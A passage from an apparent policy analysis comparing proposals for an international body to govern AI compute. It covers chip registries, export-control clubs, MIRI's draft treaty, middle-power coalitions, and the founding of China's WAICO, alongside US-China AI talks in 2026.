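- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not sell computing time to unlicensed companies.

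The IAIO would check that the country had passed the necessary laws and could enforce them. It could not punish anyone, but members would act on its findings through their own trade laws, as governments already do in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits each country's safety oversight, and if a country falls short, the US aviation regulator can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

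Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The import rule would give large markets some leverage even if they make few chips. But customs officers can't see which model wrote a piece of software, and a finished product might show no trace of the uncertified model used to make it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. The export rule looks much easier to enforce.

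Members might still be tempted to keep trading with an uncertified country and leave enforcement to others. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept selling chips to uncertified countries would then risk losing its own certificate and its access to other members' markets. This reverses the usual collective action problem, because members would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules.

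This addresses the doubt about whether members would impose a penalty that costs them sales, but it also makes the club more fragile. If a key state left, the others would have to restrict trade with one of their main partners or give up the rule. Trager and colleagues warn that such an exit could start a cascade that reduces the agreement to its weaker version, without compulsory enforcement, or ends it.

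Smaller countries could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, which would spare them the expense of building a technical agency. Aviation again offers a precedent. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan found a serious safety problem, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

Trager and colleagues would accept either a large or a small founding group. They recommend agreeing on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit, with input from all UN members. Meanwhile, a smaller group would prepare to start alone, which might make the wider group more willing to agree. Their proposal excludes military and intelligence systems because they expect arms control to take longer. This makes the agreement easier to join, but states could cheat by using military sites.

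### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe's proposal takes its name from "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower set out American plans for sharing and controlling nuclear technology. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and preventing non-members from developing or obtaining high-risk systems. The shared benefits are meant to compensate members for the burden of regulation, and the controls on non-members are meant to stop a state from gaining an advantage by refusing to regulate.

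The safety rules would be narrow. If tests showed that a model could not contribute meaningfully to a large-scale disaster, the agreement would leave it to national law. Governments would identify the relevant developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing.

At first, the club could closely resemble the committee through which Western states coordinated export controls during the Cold War. Members could later extend the controls from chips to the weights of dangerous models and to large amounts of cloud computing, since a state that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them.

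O'Keefe thinks governments would not let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. Members would therefore negotiate common standards and write them into national law. Experts from the organisation would inspect or evaluate each member's performance, and members would review one another. Powerful members would also use their own intelligence services and diplomacy, as they do in other regimes. A member that failed to comply would risk being expelled and losing frontier hardware and software.

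The design works best when private companies build the most advanced systems and governments regulate them in good faith. O'Keefe is not sure that either condition will hold. A government may be lenient with a company it regards as a national champion. It may also develop frontier systems itself, which would make it both regulator and developer, and peer review by allies might not be strict enough to compensate.

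### An importing state under the Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield wrote his proposal in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025. It borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. An International AI Agency would develop safeguards for frontier AI and monitor them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that failed to comply.

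A country with cheap electricity but no chip industry and no rules on frontier AI might want a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips. It could still buy the chips during the first three of the four phases in Belfield's plan, provided existing export controls allowed it.

1. Members set up a chip registry, and chipmakers give each chip a unique identity. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
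2. Auditors check a random sample of the records. If a chip has gone missing, the company that last held it is responsible.
3. Manufacturers add security features to new chips. One feature would confirm a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply, which takes longer if someone has moved the chip far away.
4. Members stop selling advanced chips in quantity to any state outside the agency's system.

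When the fourth phase begins, the imagined government has to decide whether to qualify. It would need a law that makes companies notify it before very large training runs, protect their models from theft, report on large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Belfield takes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging threshold for such duties and expects regulators to deal with only five to ten of the world's largest companies. A country with no frontier developer of its own would mainly supervise foreign companies that rent its data centre.

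The agency would then check whether the law was working. At first it might only compare what companies publish with the rules and with independent tests. It could later monitor the use of chips remotely, and eventually send auditors into the largest data centres. Belfield expects such inspections to take a long time to arrange, since the IAEA took 13 years from its founding to agree on a model for its inspections. If the agency was satisfied, the country could buy its 100,000 chips and return for the next generation.

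If the government refused, it could keep using the chips it already had, but they would soon fall behind. If the country held 2 per cent of the world's AI computing power when sales stopped, and the world total doubled every year, its share would fall to 1 per cent after one year and 0.25 per cent after three. A government with long-term ambitions in AI would therefore have a strong reason to join, but one that wanted only to finish a single dangerous project might already have enough chips.

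The same delay would weaken the penalty for a country that joined, bought its chips and then shut out the auditors. One remedy would be to build chips that need a regularly renewed digital permit and slow down or stop without it. Suppliers could then respond at once by refusing to renew the permit. But few governments would want another country to be able to switch off computers that their own banks and hospitals rely on, so this feature could discourage importers from joining.

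The participating states could reassess an excluded country if it later complied. A government planning to spend billions on a data centre would probably want further assurances, such as a deadline for the decision and an independent body to hear appeals.

The founders would care about even one refusal, because a single country could set itself up as a "compute haven", like a tax haven, and attract developers who wanted to avoid the rules. Belfield argues that suppliers with strict rules of their own would have no reason to sell chips to a country that undercut their safety and industries.

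### Benefit sharing as an inducement

The threat to withhold chips works best on states that want to buy many of them, and has little effect on a country that was never going to build a large data centre. Such a country might still matter, because its support would make the rules more legitimate and a developer might one day want to move there. Founders would have to offer it another incentive to join.

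*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) identifies three motives for sharing the benefits of AI: speeding up growth in poorer countries, enabling those countries to develop and regulate AI themselves, and pursuing geopolitical goals, such as by making benefits conditional on joining a safety agreement. A suppliers' club would rely mostly on the third.

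The benefits could take three forms. Founders could share the resources needed to build AI, such as compute, data, training for engineers and knowledge of methods. They could offer access to finished systems, or share the money earned from AI, for instance through a global fund.

Some of these forms work better as inducements than others. O'Keefe warns that a state might leave the agreement and keep the benefits it had received. Cloud computing avoids much of this problem because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, a provider can adjust or withdraw it at any time. Access to a model on the developer's own servers has the same advantage. Founders can also stop future payments, but they can't take back physical chips or an engineer's training. A model whose weights anyone can download gives states no reason to join.

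The terms that protect the founders make the offer riskier for the recipient. Dennis and colleagues note that a country that planned around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable if the giver withdrew them. It might also have to accept conditions, such as using only one company's cloud services, that stopped it from building its own industry. Rich countries' record on foreign aid gives recipients reason to be sceptical. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on aid. Founders could make their promises more credible by signing long contracts that they could end only after an independent finding of non-compliance.

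A subsidy could be worth a good deal to users in poor countries. Dennis and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that moderate use of an advanced model cost about $18 a month, equal to 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. They noted that prices were falling fast, so the market may deliver some of these benefits without any agreement. Better electricity and internet connections may be worth more than cloud credits in places where few people are online, such as sub-Saharan Africa, where only 37 per cent of people used the internet in 2023.

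Founders would also have to choose carefully what to give to whom. A country close to the frontier might use shared technology to catch up, which could encourage it to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. Money or access to finished systems would carry less of this risk. O'Keefe adds that the club may have to compete with Chinese aid that comes with fewer conditions, and wants likely recipients to help design the offer from the start. Involving them would slow the founding, but few countries might accept an offer that five suppliers wrote alone.

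### The club looks like a cartel

Five rich suppliers that decide who may buy chips could look like a cartel to an importing country. Trager and colleagues think a club of aligned states would be quick to set up, but that other states would see it as less legitimate and be less likely to follow its standards. Belfield acknowledges that critics could call his agreement arrogant, as they have called the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it.

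The main reply is that the club would be open to any state that met its conditions, and that the suppliers would have to meet them too. In this respect it would be fairer than the nuclear treaty, which lets five states keep their weapons and, as Trager and colleagues point out, uses inspections to verify only the others. Unlike an ordinary cartel, the club would not need to fix prices or limit total sales. O'Keefe wants to admit most states willing to accept the package, though he leaves open whether only democracies should qualify. If only democracies qualified, many importers could not join even if they met every other condition, and the charge of unfairness would be much harder to answer.

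Holding friendly states to the same standards as everyone else would also help the club defend its trade controls under trade law. World Trade Organization rules make exceptions for trade restrictions that protect life or essential security, but some of these exceptions do not cover arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. A tribunal may also ask whether a less restrictive measure would have worked. Trager and colleagues think AI trade controls would probably survive a legal challenge if they followed international standards and reduced risk.

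Even with equal rules, enforcement would be unequal because the suppliers could cut off an importer within months, while no importer could do the same to them. Founders could reduce this imbalance by giving importing states seats on the governing board and letting the agency, rather than the suppliers, decide who complied.

### China would be outside

A club of the United States and its partners would leave out China, the other leading AI power. Belfield thinks China is more likely to be left out than included because of the general rivalry between the two countries, Chinese objections to the export controls, and American fears that inspections would help Chinese espionage. He argues that the agreement would still be better for China than the existing controls because it would offer a way to regain access to chips.

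That offer may be worth less than it sounds. China would have to accept monitoring by an agency that its rivals had designed and that it had no part in running. It would also have to trust those rivals to resume sales if it complied, even though they had adopted the controls partly to slow China down.

Exclusion would also give China more reason to make its own chips. Belfield thought in 2024 that a fully domestic supply chain was years if not decades away. O'Keefe warns that if China succeeded, this would seriously weaken his framework unless it admitted China. China could then sell chips to states the club had refused, and the founders would lose the benefit meant to attract members. The suppliers would therefore do better to offer China terms early, while they still have something it needs.

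### The club depends on the United States

All three designs assume that the United States would offer chips as a reward for safe regulation, and continue to do so. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the export controls had enough support in both US parties to last for the foreseeable future. But support for controlling exports to a rival is different from support for an international safety regime, which the US government considers unnecessary. If a president could exempt a country in return for an unrelated trade deal, other governments would have little reason to earn their access through regulation.

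O'Keefe proposes agreeing on formal procedures to restrain powerful members from acting unilaterally. Trager and colleagues propose that members write the restrictions into national law, so that a government would have to use political capital to drop them. Both safeguards would make a sudden reversal harder, but only after the United States had accepted them.

In theory, the other four suppliers could start without the United States, since American chip designers depend on them. Belfield asks a similar question, whether allies could build frontier AI without the United States, and doubts that they could resist American pressure, because the East Asian allies rely on US protection against China. Dependence on Washington is therefore the most serious objection to a suppliers' club at present, and better design alone can't remove it.

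### Suppliers would lose sales

Companies would lose orders from every state that refused to join, and they would complain to their governments. The share of revenue at risk is far larger than the share of chips affected, because a single AI chip can sell for tens of thousands of dollars. According to Belfield's figures, the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

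The actual loss would depend on how scarce the chips were. Suppose manufacturers can make 100 units and customers want 120, including 12 for outsiders. If the club refuses the outsiders, the other customers still want 108, so the manufacturers sell everything they make. If customers want only 100 in total, still including 12 for outsiders, refusing them cuts sales by 12 per cent. Suppliers would therefore lose least by founding the club during a shortage, and the pressure to relax its rules would grow once supply caught up.

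Suppliers would recover the lost sales if outsiders joined, and each new member would leave fewer customers for a rival chipmaker. In the meantime, a refusal to sell finished AI chips would directly hurt American designers, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory makers, while Dutch and Japanese equipment makers would mostly lose business later, as those factories ordered less. Because the losses would be uneven, the founders might need to compensate one another before they could offer anything to outsiders.

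## Starting with the United States and China, or without them

A suppliers' club would leave China out and depend on a US government that sees no need for global controls. Some researchers therefore argue that the United States and China should found the body, because limits on compute can't work until both accept them. Others want the rest of the world to begin now, because the two rivals may not agree until it is too late.

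The disagreement arises because compute is unevenly spread. In October 2025, US companies controlled nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute, China held 15 per cent and Europe 5 per cent, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover about nine tenths of the total, and a coalition of all other countries about one tenth.

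### The case for beginning with the pair

If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a developer in a third country might take a couple of years to catch up. These estimates come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation. The extra time would let the two governments bring the remaining countries into the agreement. Scher and colleagues think nearly every state would join, though some reluctantly.

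The rivals might also want a bargain because neither knows who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers how they might divide power and resources after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. It suggests that each would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent to a 20 per cent chance of everything. Suppose a government values a share at its square root, so that each extra per cent adds less than the one before. If everything is worth 1, a guaranteed 20 per cent is worth about 0.45, while a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth 0.2.

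The bargain is less attractive to a government that expects to win. On the same scale, a guaranteed half is worth about 0.71, so a government would refuse an equal split if it thought its chance of winning was above 71 per cent. US companies hold about five times as much compute as China, and American officials may well be that confident. Both sides would also have to bind themselves in advance, since the winner would have no reason to share power afterwards.

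### The November 2025 draft agreement

MIRI's draft agreement would make the United States and China the only initial members of an Executive Council. The Council would set policy, appoint a Director-General and adopt a budget, which its members would fund. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the thresholds. Any other state could join the agreement, but it would sit on the Council only if the existing members admitted it.

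Each member would have 120 days from entry into force to find every cluster of chips above the size limit and bring it into a declared data centre. It would give the technical body a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also have to announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously.

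Companies would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger building and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Military and intelligence sites would also have to show that they were not training forbidden models, though they could rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access.

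The size limit is the computing capacity of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would exceed it. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the threshold at which the draft requires monitoring. They would need two years to reach 10^24, the threshold at which it forbids training. Someone could therefore evade monitoring with a small hidden cluster, but completing a forbidden run on it would be slow.

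Better algorithms would erode this margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 16 chips could do after two years what 144 do now. The draft would therefore restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, as well as the use of compute. The research restrictions address a real weakness, but founders would have to police their scientists as well as their data centres, and many governments that could accept a chip register would refuse to do that.

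### How the pair would bring in other states

The main incentive to join is access to chips. Sales of AI chips between members would normally go ahead, while the technical body would by default refuse sales to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent monitored computing time in member countries, but the founders could later end that access too. Scher and colleagues also mention security benefits. Members outside the Council would pay nothing toward the regular budget.

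Including China strengthens this incentive, because outsiders could no longer turn to Chinese manufacturers. The draft would also give China a strong reason to join, since it could normally buy the American chips that US export controls now deny it. That would be a large concession for the United States. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the US would give up its technological lead under their agreement.

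States that refused would first face trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. Given credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, members could resort to cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes on the hardware. Members could face these measures too. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and either hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable.

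A third country that joined would also give up a good deal of independence. If a French company wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, it would have to show the technical body its code and data. It could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, had approved it in writing. A country that expected to build its own AI industry might see little difference between this and depending on the two powers without a treaty.

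The United States and China would need some of these countries more than the Council's membership suggests, because neither could replace Dutch lithography machines or Taiwanese fabrication. The draft would also require the Council's unanimous consent for any sale of chipmaking equipment between members, so China would have to approve the sale of a Dutch machine to a South Korean factory. The Netherlands and South Korea would probably ask for Council seats before agreeing, and the draft allows the Council to admit states with particular leverage over AI.

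China would object to Taiwan joining as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Whether two founders are quicker than many

Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join, but as few as possible to have a say in changing the rules, because they expect AI to change too quickly for a large conference to keep up. The Director-General could tighten a threshold immediately if delay were dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Two governments could give that approval quickly if they agreed.

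That makes the agreement quick to change once it exists, but it does much less to speed up the founding. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty on and off for nine years before signing it in 1991, and it took effect in 1994. An agreement between two parties is also fragile. When the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations, no other members remained to keep it going.

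Under the draft, a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site needs the consent of every Council member, so either founder could also block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect each founder to rely on its own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom other members would offer asylum. These methods may well be enough to raise suspicion, but the accused government would still decide whether inspectors could check the site.

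The best argument for a small founding group is therefore that neither the United States nor China can be replaced. If either stayed out, it could keep training at the frontier, and the other would be unlikely to accept a cap for long.

### A treaty that stops development only under certain conditions

A government that rejects an immediate ban might still commit to stopping development if the danger proved real. Scholefield and colleagues proposed such a conditional treaty in their March 2025 review. Under it, development above a compute threshold could continue with audits unless the network of national safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable and ordered a pause.

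A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated could sign the conditional treaty and expect to lose very little. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance that auditors will find an unacceptable risk and trigger a pause. If a pause would impose a burden of 50 units and the audits a burden of 1, joining has an expected burden of 6, compared with 50 for an immediate ban.

If the network ordered a pause, the order would probably apply first to the country with the most advanced developer, whose government would have a strong reason to dispute the test results. MIRI's draft avoids this by fixing the cap in advance. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that governments must stop development before anyone trains such a model, because afterwards they would also have to control its use.

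The conditional treaty still looks easier to found. It could begin with governments that already have safety institutes, which in early 2025 included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the EU. But like the MIRI draft, it would need China, because a pause that applied to only one side would put that side at a disadvantage.

### US-China talks in late 2026

The United States and China were discussing AI by late 2026, but they had announced no measures to count, inspect or limit chips. They agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to begin new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former US officials argued that the talks would help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first session took place in September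 as part of trade negotiations.

President Trump then received President Xi at the White House. The two sides agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

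A week after Bessent's speech, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

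Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their full agreement that begins with similar steps. The two governments would first make joint declarations about responsible use, then open secure channels between senior officials. Next, they would notify each other of large training runs and confidentially disclose the location and capacity of their data centres. Such notices would be the first step towards governing compute, and neither government has announced any.

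But in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in other countries. Bessent said that China could buy nothing better than Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that it was ordering few of those while it built its own supply. The MIRI draft would offer China access to advanced chips in return for joining, but the United States was restricting that access and China was coming to need it less.

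### The case for middle powers moving first

Middle powers are states such as Germany, Japan, India and Britain, which have considerable resources but can't match either superpower on their own. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* warns that if they wait, they may ally themselves with one superpower because they can neither win the race to superintelligence nor stop it. They would then have to hope that the superpower respects their sovereignty after it wins, which the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager". An alliance would also leave them exposed to an accident, since they would have no control over how safely the superpower built its systems.

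The main proposals for acting together differ in purpose. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) proposes that middle powers build frontier models together. *AI Multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan) suggests that a small coalition jointly own and govern its AI infrastructure. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that middle powers restrict dangerous research at home and penalise it elsewhere. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* comes closest to proposing a compute body. Its International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would at first make decisions much as the European Coal and Steel Community did.

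| Proposal | What founders would do together | What a founding state would get |
|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Pool compute, money and researchers to train frontier models | Advanced AI that it can run itself, for part of the cost |
| Taylor and Tan | Share compute, data and models, with a 36-month plan | Joint projects in green energy trade, valuing nature and monitoring biological threats |
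| *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* | Accept limits and impose common trade penalties on outsiders | No duties until the coalition is large, and partners who share any retaliation |
| *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* | Put compute under joint control | Protection against domination by one state or company |

### Pooling compute

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* explains why sharing makes most sense for training. Training a model is like writing a book, and using the model is like printing copies. The cost of writing is the same however many people read the book. If ten governments split a $3 billion training run equally, each would pay $300 million and could then run the model on its own computers. Some methods also let national computing centres contribute to joint training without sending their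 data abroad, and French and British institutions are working on these together.

The partners would have a respectable amount of hardware. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 graphics chips, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together, the gigafactories would have at least half a million chips, and half a million is roughly 2.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips Epoch AI counts worldwide. But the EU has committed a little over €20 billion, while large American technology companies announced more than $300 billion of AI investment in 2025 alone.

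Advocates also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who grew up in France or India and now work for American companies, so it overstates how many the partnership could easily recruit. Leicht's *The Moonshot* is more sceptical, concluding from years of failure that middle powers are not set up to compete at the frontier. Even well-funded companies have struggled, and xAI now rents out compute to its competitor Anthropic.

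A joint laboratory could develop into a compute governance body. The partners would need a common record of their chips, rules for sharing them and some way to check how each site used its allocation. Governments that already did this for a joint project would find it easier to extend the same checks to private data centres. But as a third competitor, the laboratory could speed up the race that a compute body is supposed to slow. Founders could reduce this risk by agreeing at the outset to submit their own large training runs to outside inspection.

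Governments could also buy chips jointly. They might get better terms from a seller, and they would start with a shared stock of compute that the new body could supervise. But most of the chips are American designs, so the United States could refuse to license the sale. A joint purchase would work best for a coalition that the US government tolerated, at least initially.

### Agreeing limits without the superpowers

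*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that members adopt verification rules like those in MIRI's draft. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of non-members' AI services. If a non-member pursued increasingly dangerous research, the coalition would impose targeted sanctions, then an embargo, and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. All members would act at the same time so that no single country faced all the retaliation.

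None of this would begin until the members accounted for at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Wealthy countries could meet the economic condition quite easily, but the EU has only about 450 million people, less than 6 per cent of the world total. The coalition would almost certainly need India or several other populous countries, and those governments could ask for a lot in return, such as a share of the pooled compute.

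The restrictions would hurt the founders from the first day. Nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China, so members would limit their own companies' access to the best AI systems while American and Chinese companies kept using them. The proposal relies on later members to reverse this imbalance. As the coalition grew, outsiders would lose more trade, and either superpower could isolate the other by joining. But the first members would be at a disadvantage for years without knowing whether the imbalance would ever reverse.

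The United States could also offer each member a separate deal to leave, or threaten its exports and military protection. Heavy penalties would discourage members from leaving but make governments more cautious about joining. Such a coalition would probably hold together only if its leaders believed that superintelligence threatened their countries' survival, whoever built it.

### Bargaining with the supply chain

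Some middle powers have leverage that doesn't depend on owning much compute. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could together offer or withhold their parts of the chip supply chain. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes using this leverage to bargain with the United States. It argues that the United States needs its allies to beat China, and that these allies should help but demand things in return, such as equal access to frontier AI and a say in how military systems behave.

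This may be more realistic than sanctions against Washington, but it offers less to a compute body. Each ally would be tempted to seek a private arrangement, and the bargain would depend on continued rivalry with China, which a global agreement is meant to reduce. Chatham House notes that the United Arab Emirates, for example, became the first international partner in the American Stargate data-centre project, and that middle powers are not forming alliances to pool their resources.

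Allies could use the same leverage to ask for rules on compute. For example, they might offer the United States a secure supply of chipmaking equipment if it reported its large clusters to a joint registry. Reporting would burden Washington less than a cap would, and it would give the allies information they don't have now.

### A US-led project with democratic partners

An intermediate option would include the United States from the start and invite China later. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The model is Intelsat, through which states jointly ran communications satellites. The proposed organisation's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New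 Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop the models. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would require monitoring large clusters in every member country. That would make the project a compute body too, though Forethought presents it mainly as a way to build AGI more safely. A monopoly would let the developers slow down at dangerous moments without losing to a competitor.

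Each founder's ownership share would determine most of what it paid and received. The United States would hold 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them, an average of just under 2 per cent each. Later members, including large companies, could buy another 23 per cent, and the project would reserve 10 per cent for all countries that followed its rules. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. At that price, the eight smaller founders would together have to pay more than $150 billion.

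They would also get physical safeguards. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have a switch that could shut the centres down. If the technology allowed, the project would encrypt the models' weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use the weights unless two thirds of the founders agreed. These protections may matter more to a small founder than votes, because the United States would have a majority on ordinary decisions.

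A country could benefit without joining the project. If it stopped training frontier models, it would receive cheap but limited access to the project's AI, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and part of the reserved ownership. A country that kept training them would lose all trade in AI products. This is a generous offer to a country with no frontier developer, since it would be giving up training it was not doing anyway.

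Forethought suggests that the smaller democracies form a coalition before approaching the United States, so they can bargain as a group. They could offer to share costs and secure the supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold equipment, start a rival project, or buy large numbers of chips and use them only in an international project. Forethought accepts that many of these threats are far from likely today, but expects governments to act differently if they believe AGI is close. It thinks governments are less likely to believe this than to see AI as another major technology, like electricity.

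Earlier proposals would make joining more valuable by banning large private projects everywhere. Scholefield and colleagues describe one that would allow training above 10^23 FLOP only in an international laboratory, and another that would set the limit at 10^24 FLOP. A state that wanted frontier AI would then have to join, because its own companies would not be allowed to build it.

China is the weak point of the US-led version. Forethought would invite China to join later and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. China would still be buying a minority share in a project that its main rival controlled. If China refused, the project would be racing against it, and members would be under pressure not to slow AI development, even though the power to do so was supposed to justify the project.

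### Coverage or delay

Nine tenths of the world's compute would lie outside a middle-power coalition, which gives advocates of starting with the United States and China a strong objection to it. Members would remain exposed to an accident outside the coalition, however well they kept their own rules. The Carnegie Endowment cautions that the two superpowers may also try to thwart initiatives by middle powers.

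Advocates of middle powers can reply that waiting for the United States and China lets the two governments with the most to lose decide whether anything happens. The US government wants to keep its lead, and the talks with China have produced no commitment on compute. Delay also weakens everyone else's position. The Paris Peace Forum warns that latecomers will face higher costs and lose talent, and *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* doubts that even economic isolation would deter a superpower that thought it was close to winning. Scher and colleagues themselves expect chips to become harder to track the longer governments wait.

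Which objection matters more depends on what the body would do first. A cap on training would achieve little without the United States and China, and a coalition that adopted one without them would mostly hold back its own developers. A registry could start without either country if Taiwan took part, because members could then count most new chips when they are packaged, even though they owned few of them.

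Taiwan would have to disclose where its customers' chips went, and the United States could press it not to. But reporting the number of chips is a much smaller demand on Taiwan than cutting off sales, and the United States might find the figures useful for its own export controls. Meanwhile, the other members could test inspections in their own data centres. If the United States and China later wanted an agreement, they could adopt a working method instead of having to invent one while suspecting each other of cheating.

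## Starting with every state that is willing

Some advocates would let any government become a founding member of the body, however little compute it has. They would recruit members by offering help, whereas a suppliers' club would threaten to withhold chips. The largest recent test of this approach is WAICO, which China proposed in 2025. WAICO does not restrict compute, but its founding shows which governments will join an AI organisation when membership requires little of them.

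### The case for an open founding

Many developing countries complain that others have set the agenda on AI. In a May 2026 policy brief, the South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, argues that governments discuss AI in too many overlapping forums, and that this has sometimes sidelined poorer countries' priorities. It considers the UN the most viable place to bring these discussions together.

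Supporters also want a fairer distribution of compute. Fabro Steibel, who directs the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, told an internet governance forum in June 2025 that Brazil had 1 per cent of the world's data centres and 0.2 per cent of its computing power, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). Brazil has about 2.6 per cent of the world's people, so its share of compute is roughly a thirteenth of its share of population. A treaty that froze every country's holdings at today's level would make that gap permanent, so governments with little compute have good reason to ask for help before discussing limits.

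Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said in Shanghai in July 2026 that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning". He argued that countries must first be able to use the technology, according to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* in India's World.

Supporters also appeal to sovereign equality. In a compute body, this would most naturally mean one vote per member, so Kenya would have as much say as China over which data centres must report. States may be more willing to follow a rule they helped to write. But the United States would be unlikely to join a body in which dozens of states with few chips could outvote it on how it uses its own chips. Founders would probably have to give the states with the most chips some protection, at least on decisions about limits.

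Admitting every willing state at the founding and offering members help also removes most of the risk of joining first. In the ten-state model, a state that joined alone lost 3 because it restrained itself while nobody else did. If membership instead brings help worth 1 and requires only reports that reduce its payoff by 0.2, a lone member gains 0.8. A government can then join without guessing who will follow. But somebody has to pay for the help, and in WAICO's case that was mainly China.

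### How China recruited the founders

The Chinese government proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes the proposal as a response to calls from the Global South (broadly, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) to close the gap in access to AI. Xu (2025), a CGTN commentator, presents it as a remedy for growing divisions over technology.

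A year of multilateral consultations followed, according to *Shanghai Hosts Landmark Signing Ceremony Establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) from KPL, the Lao state news agency. AsiaOne noted that no country announced during that year that it would join. Then 29 states signed on 16 July 2026, with the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, present. Because they signed at a single ceremony, no government except China had to commit itself publicly before the others.

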